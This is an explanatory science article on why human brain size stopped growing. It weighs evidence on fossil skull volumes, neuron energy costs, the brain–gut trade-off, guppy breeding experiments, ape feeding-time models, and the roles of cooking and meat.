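# Limits on human brain size: energy, birth, childhood and heat, and what they imply for artificial intelligence

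## How large is the human brain, and what does it cost to run?

The adult human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres (cc), more than three times that of a chimpanzee, and uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest. Three million years ago, the brains of human ancestors were hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. They then roughly tripled in volume before they stopped growing, though researchers disagree about when that happened. Some biologists and anthropologists think the disadvantages of a still larger brain would have been too great. Others suspect its benefits would have been too small to outweigh even modest disadvantages.

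### Brain volumes, living and fossil

Brain tissue rarely fossilises, so anatomists estimate the brain size of extinct species from endocranial volume, the volume of the space inside the skull. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* describes how sediment sometimes fills an empty braincase and hardens into a natural cast. Otherwise, researchers make a cast and measure its volume by the water it displaces, or they scan the skull with X-rays (computed tomography, or CT) and compute the volume. These methods can give different volumes for the same skull. For one skull from Ngawi in Java, water displacement gave 870 cc and a CT scan gave 959 cc, according to Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, though they think a fossil's condition usually matters more than the method. Endocranial volume also slightly overstates brain size,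 because fluid, membranes and blood vessels share the space.

Tattersall and colleagues list these averages for chimpanzees and for some of the hominins, the members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees:

| Species | Mean endocranial volume (cc) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 405 | not given |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 461 | 9 |
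| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 15 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| Living people | 1,330 | more than 500 |

The fossil samples are small, and individuals vary a lot. The fifteen *Homo erectus* skulls range from 780 to 1,225 cc. Some australopiths, the upright-walking African hominins in the second and third rows, had smaller brains than some living gorillas. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives the gorilla range as 372 to 623 cc.

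Growth was also uneven. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, plotted the volumes of 193 fossil skulls against their age and used a statistical procedure to estimate from the data when the trend changed. The line is nearly flat for the first five million years or so, at around 450 cc, and turns upward about 2.1 million years ago. Weber left out *Homo floresiensis* (one skull, 426 cc) and *Homo naledi* (about 512 cc), which lived within the last 300,000 years or so with brains of australopith size. Adding them back barely changed the result, but they show that small-brained hominins survived long after large-brained ones appeared. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that either species belongs in *Homo*, and they argue that brains grew larger independently in at least three lineages of the genus.

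### Large compared with what?

Absolute brain size is simply the volume or the mass. By that measure humans are nowhere near the top: a sperm whale's brain weighs about 10 kilograms, as *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* notes. Large bodies tend to come with large brains, whatever the animal does with them, and this is why researchers also use relative brain size, which compares a brain with what is expected for an animal of that body size. The usual index is the encephalization quotient, which the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed:

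encephalization quotient = measured brain size ÷ brain size expected for that body size

The expected value comes from a curve fitted to a set of reference species. A quotient of 1 means the brain is the expected size for that body, and a quotient of 2 means it is twice that size.

An animal's quotient depends on which reference species are used to fit the curve, and for most fossil skulls nobody knows the body weight. *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023) calls the use of the quotient as a stand-in for intelligence contentious. It cites an extinct, plant-eating dwarf elephant from Sicily whose quotient reached 5 and perhaps 7, which is in the range of the genus *Homo*.

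Humans do stand out on a third measure, the number of nerve cells (neurons). *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports 57.5 billion neurons in a whale brain of 2,684 grams. The human brain has little more than half that mass but holds about 86 billion. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles most perception and reasoning. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* describes this as the highest cortical count on record for a mammal.

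### The running cost

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body mass and accounts for about 20% of the resting metabolic rate, the energy a body uses per day at rest. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the brain's energy use as about 400 kilocalories a day. That is an average of a little over 19 watts, about the power of a small light bulb.

Twenty watts is a rounded figure from the middle of a range of estimates. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) uses a figure of 17.0 watts, from a summary of brain scans that track the uptake of glucose, the brain's main fuel. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimates 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Estimates of the brain's share of the body's energy use also vary, from about 15 to 25 percent. Some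 papers give this share as a percentage of the body's "energy budget" without making clear whether they mean the resting rate or total energy expenditure, which includes activity and therefore makes the brain's share smaller.

Other animals use a smaller share of their energy on the brain. Mink, Blumenschine and Adams (1981), in *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates*, compared 42 species, from fish to whales, and worked out the share of resting metabolism used by the brain and spinal cord. Most species fell between 2.7 and 7.7%, but every primate was above 10%. The lowest values included 2.0% for the elephant, 0.5% for the finback whale, and 2% or less for horses, cows, pigs and chickens, perhaps because farmers have bred livestock for bulk. Mink and colleagues calculated many of these values instead of measuring them. *The significance of the subplate for evolution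 and developmental plasticity* gives lower estimates of 3–4% for most mammals and about 8% for monkeys and apes. By either set of estimates, the human share is unusually high even for a primate.

The brain makes up 2–3% of body mass in mice, monkeys and humans alike, yet it uses about 8% of the body's energy in a mouse, 13% in a monkey and 20–25% in a human (Herculano-Houzel and Rothman, 2022, *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*). The difference comes from the rest of the body, which burns less energy per gram in larger animals, and not from the brain's share of body mass. Whole-body metabolism rises only with body mass to the power of 2/3 or 3/4, while the brain's glucose use rises with brain mass to the power of 0.87.

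So if the brain stays at 2% of body mass, its share of the body's energy must rise as the animal gets bigger. With the 3/4 figure, the share grows with mass to the power of 0.12. A human brain has about 3,600 times the mass of a mouse's, and 3,600 to the power of 0.12 is about 2.7, so the mouse's 8% becomes roughly 21% in a human. Using 2/3 instead gives a result that is far too high, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it. Most large mammals avoid this increase because their brains are much smaller relative to their bodies, whereas a 70 kg human has the same brain-to-body proportion as a mouse.

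### What the energy pays for

Pumps in a neuron's membrane push charged sodium atoms out of the cell, which maintains a voltage across the membrane (the resting potential). When the neuron fires, sodium rushes in and a pulse (the action potential) travels down its output fibre. At the end of the fibre, the pulse can release chemicals across a junction (the synapse). These chemicals open channels in the next cell, so sodium enters there too. The pumps then have to push all this sodium back out. They are powered by ATP, the molecule in which cells carry usable energy, and use one ATP for every three sodium atoms.

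Researchers can therefore build an energy budget from the bottom up by estimating how much sodium enters at each step. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) did this for the rat cortex in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. In their model, synapses use 44% of the energy, action potentials 16% and resting potentials 15%. The remaining 25% goes to housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out proteins.

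These shares are less certain than they look. An earlier version of the budget attributed 47% of signalling energy to action potentials, because it used a figure from the squid's giant nerve fibre, which lets in four times as much sodium as it needs. Mammalian cortical neurons turned out to let in only about 24% more than the minimum, and the share fell to 21%. The housekeeping share remains the least certain, with estimates as high as 50% for the whole brain. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that maintaining membrane voltage takes at least half of the total, much more than in the rat model. Part of that difference may come from how the energy is classified, since the same pumps maintain a resting cell's voltage and restore it after a signal.

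Researchers agree more closely on how little energy hard thinking adds. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, whose review Quanta Magazine describes, found that demanding tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest. *The restless brain* gives much the same figure. The owner of a large brain therefore has to feed it every day, asleep or awake, whether or not there is a problem worth solving.

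### Twice the neurons, twice the bill

Herculano-Houzel tested whether energy use per neuron changes with brain size. Many researchers had assumed that larger brains contain larger neurons that each use more energy, but larger brains might instead have been more efficient, as larger machines often are. For each of six species, she multiplied the published rate of glucose use per gram of brain by the brain's mass, then divided by her own count of its neurons.

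| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Glucose use of whole brain (micromoles per minute) | Use per neuron (billionths of a micromole per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 0.37 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 31 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 65 | 6.0 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 468 | 5.4 |

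The number of neurons varies about 1,200-fold across the table, but the energy each neuron uses varies only 1.4-fold, with no trend from small brains to large. A brain's total energy use therefore rises nearly in proportion to its number of neurons, by about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion. On this account, human brain tissue is not special, and the brain uses a lot of energy because it has so many neurons. A human brain with 10% more neurons would need roughly 50 more kilocalories a day.

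The rule is based on only six species, and Herculano-Houzel and Rothman acknowledge that no others have suitable whole-brain measurements. It also averages over very different cells. About 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, but de Sousa and colleagues estimate that it uses only about 10% of the brain's energy. A cortical neuron uses at least ten times as much energy as a cerebellar one. The average holds across mammals because the numbers of cortical and cerebellar neurons increase together. A species that added only cortical neurons would need far more energy for each one than the average suggests.

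Physics does not seem to require neurons to use as much energy as ours do. Bird neurons use much less, as von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) found in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*. Why mammalian neurons use as much as they do is an open question. The usual view is that blood vessels deliver whatever the neurons need. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman propose instead that the network of fine vessels limits the supply, and neurons function on what it delivers.

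### Too costly, or of too little use?

Suppose a restaurant owner is deciding how many cooks to employ. Wages are a *constraint* because each additional cook adds to the owner's costs. The owner also faces a *trade-off*, where gaining more of one thing means losing some of another, because money spent on a cook can't be spent on a waiter. If the kitchen has room for only six cooks, or revenue covers only six wages, then six is the *ceiling*. The fourth cook may add forty meals a night, the fifth twenty and the sixth only five, because they all share one stove. This is an example of *diminishing returns*, where each additional unit brings less benefit than the one before.

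Anthropologists cannot tell from the size of fossil skulls alone why human brains stopped growing. The brains may have reached a ceiling, or more brain may have become of little use. A constraint is anything that makes a larger brain impossible or adds to its disadvantages, whatever its benefits. A ceiling is the size beyond which a constraint prevents further growth or makes the disadvantages too great. Both explanations can be partly true, because growth may stop at the point where the disadvantages of more brain begin to outweigh the benefits. In that case, either smaller disadvantages or greater benefits would have favored a larger brain.

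Researchers have suspected several limits on brain size. A larger brain needs more food every day or energy savings elsewhere in the body. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Children with large brains take many years to grow up, and somebody must feed them in the meantime. Nearly all the energy a brain uses becomes heat, which the blood has to carry away. Nerve signals have farther to travel in a larger brain and may arrive too late to be useful. Past some size, extra neurons may also have done too little for survival and reproduction to outweigh even small disadvantages.

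## Did smaller guts pay for larger brains?

In 1995 the anthropologist Leslie Aiello and her colleague Peter Wheeler proposed that human ancestors offset the energy used by a larger brain with a smaller gut. This idea, the expensive-tissue hypothesis, became widely accepted, but it has held up poorly as a general rule for mammals, and newer measurements of human energy use have weakened the reasoning behind it. Even so, the human gut is unusually small for a primate of our size, and a small gut does save energy.

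### The argument of 1995

Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution* compares a 65 kg man with an average mammal of the same weight. The man's brain burns 14.6 watts and the mammal's would burn 3.0, yet his whole body burns about as much at rest as the mammal's would. Other large-brained mammals don't generally have high resting metabolic rates for their size either. If the man's brain uses nearly 12 watts more but his total is no higher, some other part of his body must use less.

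Aiello's figures for the same man show where savings might come from:

| Organ | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Total watts | Share of resting metabolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16.1% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 18.9% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.8% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 7.7% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.9% |

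The brain, liver, gut, heart and kidneys make up less than 7% of his body mass but burn nearly 70% of his resting energy. Aiello and Wheeler compared each of them with the size they would expect in a 65 kg primate. The heart and kidneys were about as heavy as expected. The brain was 850 grams too heavy, and the gut was 781 grams too light, at only about 60% of its expected mass. Multiplying these differences by the energy each organ burns per kilogram gives:

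extra brain: 0.850 kg × 11.2 watts per kg = 9.5 watts

smaller gut: 0.781 kg × 12.2 watts per kg = 9.5 watts

The extra energy the larger brain uses and the energy the smaller gut saves each come to a little under 200 kilocalories a day, so on these figures the smaller gut offsets the extra brain tissue almost exactly. But estimates of the brain's energy use vary too much to support so close a match. On Herculano-Houzel's figure of 25 watts for a brain of about 1.5 kg, the extra 850 grams would use 14 watts, and the smaller gut would offset only two-thirds of that.

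Aiello also explains why no other organ could have freed enough energy. The heart has to be large enough to pump blood around the body, and the kidneys have to produce sufficiently concentrated urine. The liver stores the glucose that the brain depends on, so it can't shrink as the brain grows. Muscle uses so little energy per kilogram that the body would have to replace 19 kg of it, or 70% of the total, with tissue that used none. The gut can shrink more because its size depends on diet as well as body size. An animal that eats leaves needs a large gut to ferment them, while fruit, oily seeds and meat are easier to digest.

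A better diet was therefore what Aiello calls a "prime releaser". It allowed the body to fuel a larger brain, but something else, such as the demands of living in larger groups, had to make a larger brain useful.

Aiello and Wheeler also found that, among 18 species of monkeys and apes, those with large guts for their size tended to have small brains for their size (a correlation of −0.69). Red howler monkeys have relatively large guts and small brains, and tufted capuchins have the reverse. Guts don't fossilise, but an early *Homo* skeleton from Nariokotome in Kenya has a narrower abdominal region than the australopiths had, and Aiello infers that there was less room for a gut.

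### A hundred mammals

Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea on 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. Earlier researchers had often taken organ weights from old publications. Ana Navarrete spent more than two years dissecting fresh or frozen carcasses and weighing their organs, according to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?*. The team also subtracted fat from each animal's body weight before comparing it with the animal's organs, so that a fat animal would not seem to have a small brain for its size.

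They found no link between relative brain size and relative gut size. The primatologist Robert Martin told National Geographic that researchers could now abandon the hypothesis. Aiello and Wheeler replied that it concerned humans and that they had never meant it as a rule for all mammals. They had also acknowledged in their original paper that energy saved in other ways could have fueled the extra brain tissue.

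That reply is partly fair, because a trade-off can happen once, in one lineage, without being a general rule. But Aiello and Wheeler had also used monkeys and apes as evidence, and Aiello wrote that animals with poor diets and large guts cannot have relatively large brains. In Navarrete's 23 primates, larger brains went with larger guts. Karin Isler, who led the study, suspects her team may have overestimated the lean size of lemurs and some other small-brained primates, which store fat in odd places such as their tails. The primates were also all captive, and Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* notes that captive animals are more likely to be over- or underweight. The primate result is therefore weak evidence against a trade-off, but it gives no support for one.

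The mammals with larger brains had less body fat. Navarrete suggests that an animal can survive a lean season either on stored fat or by being clever enough to find food, and that fat slows the animal down and makes it use more energy to move. The pattern did not hold among the primates. Humans are a clear exception, since fat makes up 14 to 26% of a healthy adult's body but only 3 to 10% of a chimpanzee's or bonobo's. Navarrete argues that humans can carry the extra weight because walking on two legs takes so little energy.

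The most direct test would use humans. In 2024, researchers applied causal modelling, which is meant to separate causation from correlation, to measurements of living people's brains and bodies. The estimates suggested a trade-off but were too imprecise to establish one. Even a clear result would show how bodies develop today, which may differ from how they evolved.

### Breeding for bigger brains

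A breeding experiment can show whether changing one trait also changes another, rather than just that the two occur together across species. The biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair breed before weighing the parents' brains. They bred the next generation from the offspring of parents with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that they did this in three separate populations, each starting with 75 pairs. A difference that appears in all three is unlikely to be a fluke.

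After only two generations, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and 19% fewer offspring than the small-brained fish. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report that the large-brained females also did better on a learning test. The researchers placed a card with two symbols on one side of the tank and a card with four on the other, and always put food beside the same number. Later they took the food away and watched which card each fish swam to first.

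The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish got no other food, and that a separate test of 24 females found no clear difference in how readily they ate. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males also learned a maze faster than small-brained males when the reward was a female, which makes appetite a less likely explanation for the earlier result.

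A harder test showed the limits of this advantage. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*, taught 96 female fish that food lay under a disc of one colour, red or yellow, then switched the colours ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. An animal that works out the pattern should adjust faster each time. The large-brained lines had brains about 15% larger for their body size and about 12% more neurons. They learned faster within each round but made more mistakes just after a switch, which the researchers attribute to a better memory of the old rule. Neither group got better at handling the switches, and both got worse as the test went on. By the end, the two groups were choosing correctly 68% and 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

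The large-brained fish also lived 22% shorter lives in safe laboratory conditions (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019, *Large brains, short life*). Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016) found in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses* that these fish had weaker innate immunity, the body's first line of defence. Together, the experiments are good evidence that brain tissue competes with the rest of a guppy's body for energy.

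In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello herself was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and hoped for similar work on mice. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) studied mice in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, but their lines differed in metabolic rate and had not been selected for brain size. Mice from the line with a high resting metabolic rate had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys than other mice, but not larger brains. Even so, they learned faster which bottle held sugar water, and the connections between their neurons strengthened more after stimulation.

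The mouse experiment only partly tests the gut hypothesis. Because the researchers had not bred the mice for larger brains, they could not see how a larger brain would affect the gut. All the mice also ate the same food, so none could benefit from a better diet. The results do suggest that evolution can improve learning without adding brain tissue, provided the animal burns more energy.

*The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) reports the same split across the wider literature. Studies of guppies, cichlid fish, and frogs and toads support a brain–gut trade-off. For example, *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) reports smaller guts in larger-brained cichlids from Lake Tanganyika. Studies of birds, bats, primates and mammals in general find little or no evidence of a trade-off.

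### Other ways to pay

Isler and Carel van Schaik had already proposed a broader account, the "expensive brain" framework. As Heldstab and colleagues explain it, a species can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less elsewhere. It might save energy on the gut or other organs, on movement, or on growth and reproduction, as mammals do when they mature later and breed less often.

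This framework is hard to refute because nearly any energy saving would fit it. But biologists can test one of its predictions, that animals with an unreliable food supply should have smaller brains. The brain needs a constant supply of energy. During starvation it can burn ketones, which are made from body fat, but these meet only about 60 to 70% of its needs. Heldstab and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains than relatives that don't hibernate. Migratory birds have smaller brains than birds that stay put, and species that fly farther have smaller brains still. The food an animal can find in its worst month may therefore limit its brain size more than the food it eats in an average month.

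### Humans burn more than other apes

For a long time, researchers had no direct measurements of total energy expenditure for most apes, so they estimated it from resting metabolism and the time an animal spent on each activity. Aiello (2025), in *The Homo erectus Female Revisited*, writes that these estimates were essentially wrong and explains the method that replaced them, doubly labelled water. A person or an ape drinks water containing two harmless isotopes, deuterium (a form of hydrogen) and oxygen-18. The deuterium leaves the body only in water, such as urine and sweat, while the oxygen-18 also leaves in exhaled carbon dioxide. Researchers use the difference between the two rates of loss to calculate how much carbon dioxide the body has produced, and from that how much energy it has used.

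In 2016, researchers used this method to compare humans with all the other great apes. After they adjusted for body size and physical activity, humans used more energy each day than every other group:

| Compared with | Extra energy humans use (kilocalories a day) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | about 400 |
| Gorillas | about 635 |
| Orangutans | about 820 |

Much of the difference came from a higher resting metabolic rate. The evidence for this is weaker, because most of the resting measurements for chimpanzees came from young animals, the orangutan figure came from one juvenile, and gorillas were not measured at rest. The difference in total expenditure does not depend on the resting measurements.

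The human brain is about 945 cc larger than a chimpanzee's. The extra tissue would use about 220 kilocalories a day at Aiello's rate of 11.2 watts per kilogram, or about 320 at Herculano-Houzel's higher rate. An extra 400 kilocalories a day would cover either amount, even if the gut used no less energy.

These comparisons were with apes, while the 1995 argument compared humans with the average mammal, so humans could burn more energy than chimpanzees and still be ordinary for mammals. Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans’ unique metabolism*, addressed this by comparing primates with other mammals of similar size and body composition in similar climates. Other primates used about as much total energy as expected. Humans, including people in several small-scale societies, used exceptionally large amounts of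 energy at rest, on activity and in total. Yegian and colleagues argue that other primates face a trade-off between resting and active energy use, which humans somehow overcame.

Correcting for body composition matters because humans carry a lot of fat, which burns little energy. A comparison by body weight alone therefore makes human metabolism look more ordinary than it is.

These findings refute the premise that humans use no more energy than other mammals of their size. Aiello and Wheeler had reasoned from that premise that some organ must have shrunk to offset the brain's energy use, which no longer follows. Their organ weights are unaffected, and a smaller gut still leaves more energy for other uses. So humans probably fuelled larger brains both by using more energy in total and by using less of it on the gut. Nobody has shown how much each contributed, or whether the gut shrank before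 the brain grew. The gut might have shrunk simply because the diet improved. Aiello now treats the brain–gut trade-off as one energy-saving strategy among several.

### Could gut microbes have helped?

A third possibility is that larger brains came with a change in how gut microbes affect the body's use of energy. *The primate gut microbiota contributes to interspecific differences in host metabolism* describes a test of this idea, in which Katherine Amato, a biological anthropologist at Northwestern University, and her colleagues gave gut microbes from humans, squirrel monkeys or macaques to mice raised without any microbes. Humans and squirrel monkeys are not close relatives, but both have large brains for their body size. Macaques have relatively smaller brains.

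Amato's team had expected the mice with human microbes to stand out most, according to Popular Science's *Humans may have big brains thanks to our gut*. Instead, those mice resembled the ones with squirrel monkey microbes. Both groups produced and used more energy, while the mice with macaque microbes stored more of it as fat.

The group then examined the mice's brains and reported the results in DeCasien, Aronoff and colleagues (2026), *Primate gut microbiota induce evolutionarily salient changes in mouse neurodevelopment*. The microbes changed which genes were active there, and many of the patterns matched those in the brains of macaques and humans, according to Northwestern University's *Microbes may hold the key to brain evolution* (2026). *PNAS* published the study in January and a comment piece on the same subject, *Human gut microbiota and brain evolution* (2026), on 3 February.

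The experiments included only one smaller-brained species, the macaque, so any other peculiarity of macaques, such as their diet, could explain the difference. A change in gene activity also doesn't show that a brain would grow larger. The transplants make it plausible that microbes influence whether a body burns energy or stores it, but they are not yet good evidence that microbes helped human brains to grow.

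### A limit that moved

The energy that brains need did not keep human ancestors at the brain size of an ape. Over many generations, their total energy use rose, and their guts probably shrank too. An individual can't raise their energy use in the same way just by eating more. Aiello describes a hypothesis that each species' total energy use stays within a fairly narrow range, so using more energy for one function leaves less for others. If that is right, a person born with an unusually large brain would have less energy for everything else, even though the species had evolved to use more energy in total.

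Humans also have to find enough food every day to meet their larger energy budget. Aiello cites research suggesting that hunting and gathering brings in more calories per hour than ape foraging, but with a higher risk of returning with no food. Hunting and gathering works only if people cooperate and share food. Large fat reserves help humans survive shortages, though carrying them takes energy too.

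A brain with 10% more neurons would need about 50 extra kilocalories a day. That is only an eighth of the extra energy humans already use each day compared with chimpanzees, and a few mouthfuls of food would supply it. Such a small amount seems unlikely to have made a larger brain impossible in ordinary times, but it could have mattered in a famine, or for a child who depended on others for every meal.

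## Did cooking, meat or sugar make larger brains possible?

The most food energy an animal can get in a day is the amount it gains per hour of feeding multiplied by the hours it can spend feeding. It can't use more than that for long, so this limits the size of the brain and body it can support. Human ancestors must have raised this limit, because living hunter-gatherers get about three times as much food energy per hour as chimpanzees. It is less clear which foods raised it, and when.

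### Nine hours a day of raw food

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated the limit for a primate that eats only raw food. They estimated the daily energy needs of 11 primate species from body mass, using a standard formula for resting metabolism (Kleiber's law), and divided each result by the hours the species spends feeding. This gave an hourly intake for each species, from about 10 kilocalories for a marmoset to 335 for a gorilla. The curve that best fits these values, with body mass M in kilograms, is:

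energy gained per hour = 25.35 × M^0.526 kilocalories

The body needs 70 × M^0.75 kilocalories a day. The brain needs another 6 for every billion neurons, the rate Herculano-Houzel had found the year before. A primate gets just enough food when:

hours of feeding × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × billions of neurons

For a 70 kg human with 86 billion neurons, the formula gives an intake of 237 kilocalories per hour of eating. The body needs 1,694 kilocalories a day and the brain 516, for a total of 2,210. At that rate, a person would have to eat for about 9.3 hours every day.

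Primates' energy needs rise faster with body mass than their hourly intake does, so beyond a certain size, a heavier primate has less energy left for neurons. A primate that feeds for eight hours a day could support at most 53 billion neurons, and with that many it could weigh only 24 kg. A gorilla would need 122 billion more neurons and over two more hours of feeding a day for its brain to make up 2% of its body mass, as a human's does.

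By the same formula, australopiths and *Homo habilis* needed to feed for a little over seven hours a day, much like living apes. *Homo erectus* needed more than eight hours, and Neanderthals and modern humans more than nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that hominins from *Homo erectus* onward could not have lived on an ape's raw diet.

Living apes seem close to their limit. Gorillas feed for almost eight hours a day on average, and when heavy rain interrupts them, they make up the time by resting less. Orangutans lose weight when food is scarce. Those in Borneo, where the food is poorer, have smaller braincases than those in Sumatra.

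### The assumption behind the nine hours

The result depends on the curve for hourly energy intake, which Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel inferred from the animals' energy needs and feeding times rather than measured. The model would therefore be expected to give roughly the right feeding times for apes. It also assumes that a 70 kg hominin would gain energy no faster than a typical monkey or ape scaled up to that weight. If the hominin gained twice as much per hour, the 9.3 hours of feeding would fall to less than five.

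Karin Isler, whose team tested the expensive-tissue hypothesis on 100 mammals, was unconvinced for a similar reason. She objected in National Geographic's *Why don't apes have bigger brains?* that the argument rests mainly on the gorilla, since other female apes are smaller than women. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take a long time to yield much energy, so their diet alone might explain why their brains are no bigger.

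Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, rebuilt the model without tying hourly intake to body mass. They cite estimates that hunter-gatherers in southern and eastern Africa gain 430 to 1,000 kilocalories per hour. They calculate that with similar returns, early hominins could have fed a large brain in five or six hours a day. But these hunter-gatherers cook, so their returns don't measure what a hominin could have gained without fire.

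Cornélio and colleagues also object that the 2012 model used resting energy needs, which are too low for an active animal. This has little effect on the result, because the model also used those needs to estimate hourly intake. Raising the needs by half in both places lowers the estimated human feeding time from 9.3 hours a day to about 8.6.

### The case for cooking

The primatologist Richard Wrangham has long argued that cooking helped fuel the growth of the human brain. Cooked food takes less chewing, and cooked meat takes less energy to digest. Heat also breaks down starch and other plant material, so the gut absorbs more energy from it. In the American Museum of Natural History's *Fire and the Brain*, his former student Rachel Carmody points out that early *Homo* had a larger body and brain than the australopiths but a small digestive system. She argues that early *Homo* can't simply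 have eaten more of the same food and must have found food with more calories per bite.

Researchers already knew that cooking increases the energy animals get from starchy food, but nobody had tested this for meat until Carmody's team did in *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing* (2011). According to Discover's *Why Calorie Counts Are Wrong*, mice ate ordinary pellets for six days at a time, then only sweet potato or beef for four days, served raw or cooked, and pounded or unpounded. The team weighed what the mice ate and tracked their body weight. Cooking increased the energy the mice gained from each gram of either food.

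*Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* reports the same result in another 24 mice. When the mice could eat as much as they liked, those on cooked food took in fewer calories than those on raw food but kept their weight, while the raw-food mice lost weight.

Cornélio and colleagues repeated the meat experiment with roast beef and found no benefit from cooking. Mice fed raw and cooked beef had similar changes in weight, although those fed cooked beef ate more. The evidence on meat is therefore mixed. The roast beef experiment did not include starchy food, for which the benefit of cooking is better established.

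### Was there fire in time?

Cooking requires fire, and Cornélio and colleagues graded the archaeological evidence for it. They called the evidence strong if traces of fire were clearly associated with human bones or tools, weak if the association was unclear, and very weak if the traces could be accidental and there was no association. These are some of the sites:

| Site | Age (years) | Traces | Grade |
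|---|---|---|---|
| Chesowanja, Kenya | 1.4 million | baked clay | very weak |
| Swartkrans, South Africa | 1.2 million | burnt bones | weak |
| Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa | 1 million | ash, burnt bones | weak |
| Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel | 790,000 | hearths | strong |
| Qesem Cave, Israel | 380,000 | hearths, burnt bones and food | strong |

Brains began growing long before the first strong evidence of fire. *Homo erectus* lived a million years before that evidence and already had a brain nearly twice the size of a chimpanzee's by 1.8 million years ago, as *Burn Selection* notes. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* argues that making and tending a fire takes planning, which may have been beyond a hominin with a brain hardly larger than an ape's. It proposes that fermented food started the growth instead.

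Hominins may well have used fire earlier than its surviving traces suggest. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, describes a long process that probably began with hominins exploiting natural fires, as hawks do when they catch animals fleeing the flames. He notes that a surprising number of sites from 1.5 million years ago onward contain some burnt material. Hominin jaws and teeth had also become smaller by about that time. *Burn Selection* suggests that eating cooked food might be the cause, but cutting and pounding raw food could have had the same effect.

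Cornélio and colleagues also argue that *Homo erectus* brains were about the same size before and after good evidence of fire appears. Their data fit this only loosely. Only one of the 13 entries older than 790,000 years reaches 1,075 cc, while the largest volume in each of the five later entries is at least that. Brains were growing anyway, so this difference doesn't show that cooking enlarged them. On present evidence, cooking probably came too late to start the growth, but it may have helped to sustain it.

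### The case for meat

The evidence for meat-eating is older, going back more than two million years. Cornélio and colleagues think meat and seeds, together with stone tools, explain how early hominins obtained more energy. Wrangham and Herculano-Houzel doubt that raw meat would have been enough. Herculano-Houzel and Fonseca-Azevedo point out that it is hard to chew. But Cornélio and colleagues cite research in which simple stone tools reduced the chewing that meat and tubers required. Tools also gave hominins access to fatty bone marrow.

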